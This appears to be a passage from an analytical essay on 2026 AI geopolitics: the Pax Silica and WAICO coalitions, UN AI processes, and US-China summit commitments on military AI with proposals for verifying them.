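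Describing the contest as democracies against autocracies misrepresents what a new member has agreed to. The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 without becoming more liberal or being asked to. Georgia's signature on the WAICO agreement does not show that China changed how Georgia is governed. Either signature could still matter later if the coalition adopts more demanding rules and members find it hard to leave.

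### The letter telling countries to choose

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the AI Opportunity Statement's 35 signatories. The draft says that Pax Silica is a commitment, "not merely a membership subscription", and might be incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The Next Web quotes another line from it, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

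Kazakhstan, which prompted the letter, joined Pax Silica on 26 June, and American officials celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. Kazakhstan then signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading global AI institution.

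The State Department does not appear to have sent the leaked draft letter. It declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week after the leak, it had not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as only "signaling" that a country might not be able to belong to both coalitions. Governments therefore had no official demand to answer, and none is known to have left either coalition.

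The United States would find it awkward to expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators received that year, second only to Canada. A Kazakh company also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. Pax Silica exists to secure materials like these, so Washington would hurt its own coalition by carrying out the threat of expulsion. Kazakhstan is a hedging state with a long-standing policy of working with rival powers, and its government presumably knows that expelling it would hurt the coalition.

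A smaller country with nothing Washington needs would have to take the letter more seriously. The leak might have discouraged some such countries from joining WAICO, as the total has stayed at 38 since August. But the governments keenest to join had probably signed by then, and a three-month pause is too short to be strong evidence.

The letter also supports China's argument, made in writing in July, weeks before the leak, that no country should have to take sides in AI. The China analyst Rui Ma argued that the letter could hurt the United States more than it helps, because other governments would see the United States controlling access and China offering open technology. That contrast overstates China's openness, since China was considering limits on foreign access to its own best models. Still, a government that had signed a symbolic statement in June could reasonably feel misled if it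 learned in August that it had also promised to avoid other organisations.

### Scoring the institutions

The scores that Guey and colleagues gave to fifteen AI instruments and institutions compare their aims without relying on who has joined. The researchers marked each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasises each of several principles, then combined five of the marks:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

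A positive score means that an institution leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one means that it leans towards rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2. That is the lowest score the formula allows, so there is only one way to reach it. The Act must have received full marks for rights and safety and nothing for the other three:

(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2

The highest possible score is +3, because the formula adds three principles and subtracts two. An institution that fully emphasised all five would therefore score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scored +1, but the total doesn't show whether it leans that way or simply covers everything.

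WAICO's score of +2 is based on its proposed design and may need revising now that the text of an agreement is available. The agreement mentions safety and fairness as well as cooperation, and a coder who gave it more credit for safety than the proposal received would score it lower. The five researchers, four of them at Tsinghua, have released their data so that outsiders can repeat the scoring.

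A 2025 statement on AI by the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, also scored +2, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy scored +1.5. These scores suggest that many of the governments WAICO hopes to attract had endorsed similar priorities before it existed. WAICO adds a permanent organisation, open to every state, that puts those priorities first. One objection is that the International Telecommunication Union already has universal membership and works on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that it is a technical agency, not a general forum for AI rules.

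They also predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, impose no political condition on entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a body committed to human rights and democratic values. The first two predictions look right so far, and the overlap in membership is small, with Brazil and Serbia belonging to both. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the first signatories.

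Governments that already put development first would be the most likely to join WAICO, so none of this shows that China persuaded the members of anything. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will probably work more as a place where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger bodies than as a source of rival rules. If so, its influence should show up at the UN.

### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue at the UN

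Every state belongs to the General Assembly, so the UN is a better guide to what most governments will accept than either coalition. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which called for a non-discriminatory business environment. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, and both resolutions passed without a vote.

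Support for the two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, is weak evidence of a shared norm. Neither resolution is binding, and both exclude military uses of AI. A government could support one to please Washington and the other to please Beijing without changing its own policies. The resolutions do show that in 2024 neither power thought it worth publicly opposing the other's language.

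The General Assembly set up two further AI processes in August 2025, an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN). The panel reviews and reports on evidence without prescribing policy, while the dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. A draft of the terms limited both to "the non-military domain" (UN, 2025), so neither is meant to deal with autonomous weapons. China and the G77 wanted more attention to development, while Western governments wanted more attention to rights and safety, and the mandate is broad enough to include both sets of concerns.

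The consensus broke down when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. It approved them "overwhelmingly" despite strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). With a majority that large, few of America's partners can have sided with it, so the American government was at odds with most of the world's democracies as well as with China.

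The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It was a discussion rather than a treaty negotiation, and its main product was the co-chairs' summary. Governments do not vote on such a summary, so any government can later say it never accepted a particular sentence. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

China probably gained more from these processes than the United States did, mainly because it stayed in them. Guterres attended the WAICO ceremony about a week after the Geneva meeting, and Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His presence gave a Chinese project some of the UN's respectability, which could attract governments that care about appearances. But the UN process does not promote China's norms alone. The co-chairs' summary gave human rights a prominent place, even though governments had ranked capacity-building first in earlier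 consultations.

### Has signing changed what any state does?

WAICO is too new to show whether membership changes national AI laws. Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March, before either country had signed, so WAICO can't explain them. Brazil is a better test because its Senate passed an AI bill with European-style rights in December 2024, long before the government joined WAICO. If Brazil weakened those rights and officials defended the change with arguments developed in WAICO, that would be evidence of influence. If the bill became law largely unchanged, membership would seem to have made little difference.

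Pax Silica has existed for a year, so there is more evidence of how its members act. Singapore, a founding member, and Malaysia, which has not joined, have both investigated the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, so membership doesn't explain the investigations. Membership also didn't exempt Singapore from the licence requirement that the United States imposed in November on Brazil and Indonesia, which both belong to WAICO.

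The Philippines shows that a coalition member can accept investment without accepting the rules attached to it. It joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and plans to host a 4,000-acre industrial zone for chips and AI at New Clark City. In May, Joshua Bingcang, the head of the government agency in charge of the site, said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippine government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said that the aim was to give investors legal certainty. In both accounts, the Philippines kept its own law and stayed in the coalition.

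The EU likewise joined Pax Silica in June without giving up its AI rules. The coalition may well change where companies build factories and who buys minerals from whom, but there is little sign yet that it changes what members think governments should allow AI to do.

A state that sponsors a UN text may not keep supporting the process behind it. The United States led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024 but, after a change of president, objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI less than two years later. The resolution also asked states to stop using AI that violates human rights, but few governments, if any, appear to have shut down a system and cited the resolution as the reason.

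## What the United States and China have agreed, including on military AI

Rules about dangerous models or AI weapons can achieve little if both the United States and China ignore them, so the two countries' promises to each other may matter more than the agreements either signs elsewhere. President Trump and President Xi met three times between January and November 2026, and each government described the results in its own words.

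| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military actions | Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control |

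### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Neither government mentioned AI in its main statement on the Beijing summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, focuses on trade and Taiwan.

Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). On 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), which is a much smaller commitment than a protocol.

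Anthropic's Mythos model gave both governments a reason to talk, because each came to see AI hacking tools as a real danger. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first suspected that Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Bessent worried that criminals and terrorists might get the same kind of tool.

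Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result.

### Washington: a channel for incidents

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Xi's visit in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. This is the firmest AI commitment of the year because each side confirmed it in nearly the same words.

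Neither side appears to have said what counts as an incident. It could mean the theft of a model, an AI agent hacking a foreign ministry, or a faulty system shutting down a port. If officials disagree about the definition, they will also disagree about when to call. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), though it did not present this as an AI measure.

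The two governments' accounts differ on terminology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the matching Chinese statement, published within a day, in which the State Council wrote "AI" every time. The word itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about any agreement that only one side has described.

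### Shenzhen: humans and "major" military actions

The most important commitment from Shenzhen concerns military AI. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted people to take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne).

Those are two different rules. Many warships carry a Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode detects and shoots at incoming missiles without a human approving each shot. If humans must take part in any military decision, navies would have to change how they use it. If the rule covers only major actions, navies could keep using it as they do now, and an army could keep using drones that choose their own targets, provided no single strike counts as major. Bessent then restated the narrower rule, saying that no major operation should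 be launched without a human involved. A general could follow that rule by ordering an invasion and letting software choose every target afterward.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. The wording comes from Bessent alone. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, which makes Bessent's account believable, but that appeal was general and included no promise about what the Chinese military will do.

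There is even less evidence for a broader deal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't list any. The fuller Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions human involvement and unspecified "other safeguards". The guardrails shouldn't count as an agreement until one of the governments publishes something about them.

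It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place separately from the Shenzhen meeting. The Korea Times thought the promise probably referred to that meeting. If so, the dialogue was part of an hour of talks that also covered Iran, shipping and farm exports, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Reuters mentioned no AI agenda items for the leaders' mid-December meeting at the G20 summit in Miami. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to take up AI governance because, according to Stan, the United States has asked it not to.

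### Earlier commitments on military AI

Governments have made several similar promises since 2023, many of them at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The table shows what the United States and China did each time.

| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
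| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 (152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions) | For | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions) | Against | Abstained |
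| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of these is binding. By late 2024, 58 states had agreed in the political declaration that military AI should be used under a human chain of command, be tested, and be possible to switch off if it behaves in unintended ways. Only 35 of the 85 governments present at A Coruña signed. The UN resolutions have mainly kept up pressure for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

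In the Biden–Xi statement, the closest precedent for Shenzhen, both presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, so it is far clearer than a rule about major military actions.

### Whose norms were they, and who moved?

The United States, Britain and France declared the nuclear commitment in 2022. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, and six months later Xi did. This is better evidence of influence than most of the AI laws and coalitions provide, because the United States made a specific request and China met it.

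MacCarthy and Schonander argue instead that each side kept humans in control of nuclear decisions for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This seems right about China's behaviour, because the Communist Party guards its command of the army closely and was never likely to hand those decisions to software. The United States probably changed only what China was willing to say in public.

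The United States also proposed the incident channel. China accepted it quickly, but by then its officials had their own fears about Mythos. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. This is hard to reconcile with the American lead in both models and computing power.

China has a stronger claim than the United States to "human control" as a principle for all AI, because its governance proposals have used the phrase since 2023. On weapons, both governments' positions are loose enough that they can endorse human involvement without giving anything up. Since 2012 American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets a commander switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets. China says it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers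 only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon.

The US position has changed more than China's, mostly away from support for shared texts. The United States voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. In February 2026 it did not sign the A Coruña declaration, and the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Nine months later, according to Bessent, Trump agreed to a limit on autonomous military action. The simplest explanation is that the administration objects less to restraint than to anyone else imposing it. It rejected terms written by a company and by an international majority, then accepted vaguer ones that the two presidents could interpret for themselves.

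### Trump against rules, Xi for human control

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This runs against the common view that liberal democracies ask for safety and China wants few restrictions.

In Washington, too, each government had presented the other as agreeing with it. Hours before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was "China's position also", and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, compares this with the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi said AI "must be kept under human control" and Trump agreed that the two countries should strengthen cooperation.

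Xi's appeals do not make China the leader on safety. China gives up little by making them, and it benefits from restraint in frontier AI development because it is behind. Xi also did not say which humans should be in control. In a one-party state, keeping AI under human control includes keeping it under the Party's control, which is compatible with every political restriction Chinese developers already apply.

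The summits show that governments can agree on AI safety without addressing rights. None of the AI commitments that either side has reported mentions surveillance, discrimination, free expression or the right to challenge a decision. An electoral democracy and a closed autocracy could agree to keep AI away from terrorists and out of the chain of command for major operations, and other governments could copy them, without spreading any liberal norm.

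### Can two powers set a floor for everyone?

People who think so can point out that the United States and China are the critical states for almost any norm about frontier AI. Their companies and militaries account for most of the danger, and if both countries treat some use of AI as unacceptable, smaller countries would find it awkward to defend that use. A modest set of minimum limits also doesn't require the two to trust each other. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for an approach in which each side shares its tests and safeguards and neither makes its own conduct depend on the other's, though they say the talks should not aim at shared norms.

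Others want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks it should produce agreements that constrain Chinese development and, modestly, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biological security and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much too soon. They also want export controls kept out of the talks. This has roughly happened, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington announced its November chip rule.

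The sceptical view is that an unverified statement sets no norm. The text of the Shenzhen commitment, if one exists, is not public. Nobody can accuse a government of breaking a rule whose key terms are undefined, and a government that isn't accused has no need to justify its conduct. Such justifications are usually the evidence that a norm exists. The commitment may also rule out only actions that neither military was planning.

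For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on military AI. The nuclear statement could serve as a minimum standard because both presidents made it, in a sentence that other governments can repeat and hold them to. China could easily give the Shenzhen commitment the same standing by publishing the same sentence as the United States. Even then, the commitment would leave out Russia, which voted against the UN resolutions, and every government that had no say in it. China itself holds that small groups of countries should not take over global governance, and that objection would apply to norms set by two countries.

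### What verification would require

The two governments would first have to define their terms. "Major" could refer to the number of troops, the expected deaths or whether an attack crosses a border. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each target, approves the whole operation, or monitors it and can stop it.

An agreement to require human approval for strikes would be hard for the United States and China to verify. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can't show whether a person approved a strike, because a software change can let a drone that once waited for permission act alone. Inspectors could learn more inside a command centre, but neither military is likely to let the other in.

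Record-keeping is a more realistic option. Each military could log who approved every major operation and when, then give the other side a short digital fingerprint computed from that day's log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If a dispute arose later, the accused government could disclose the log, and the other could recompute the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This wouldn't detect entries that were false from the start.

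The record would also not show how carefully the officer had reviewed each target. An officer who approves 600 targets proposed by an AI system in a ten-hour shift has an average of one minute for each, and every entry could carry a human name without any of the targets having been seriously examined. Rules on how much time and information the officer must have would matter more than the signature but would be harder to agree on.

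The incident channel is much easier to test, because both sides will know whether anyone answers. Having a line does not guarantee that it will be used. China declined an American request for a call between defence ministers in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments could hold unannounced test calls every month, record how long each takes to reach someone with authority, and rehearse a response to an invented incident, such as an AI agent of unknown origin attacking a power grid. If they did this for a year, and then used the channel in a real emergency even when silence would have been more convenient, other governments would have a working practice to copy.
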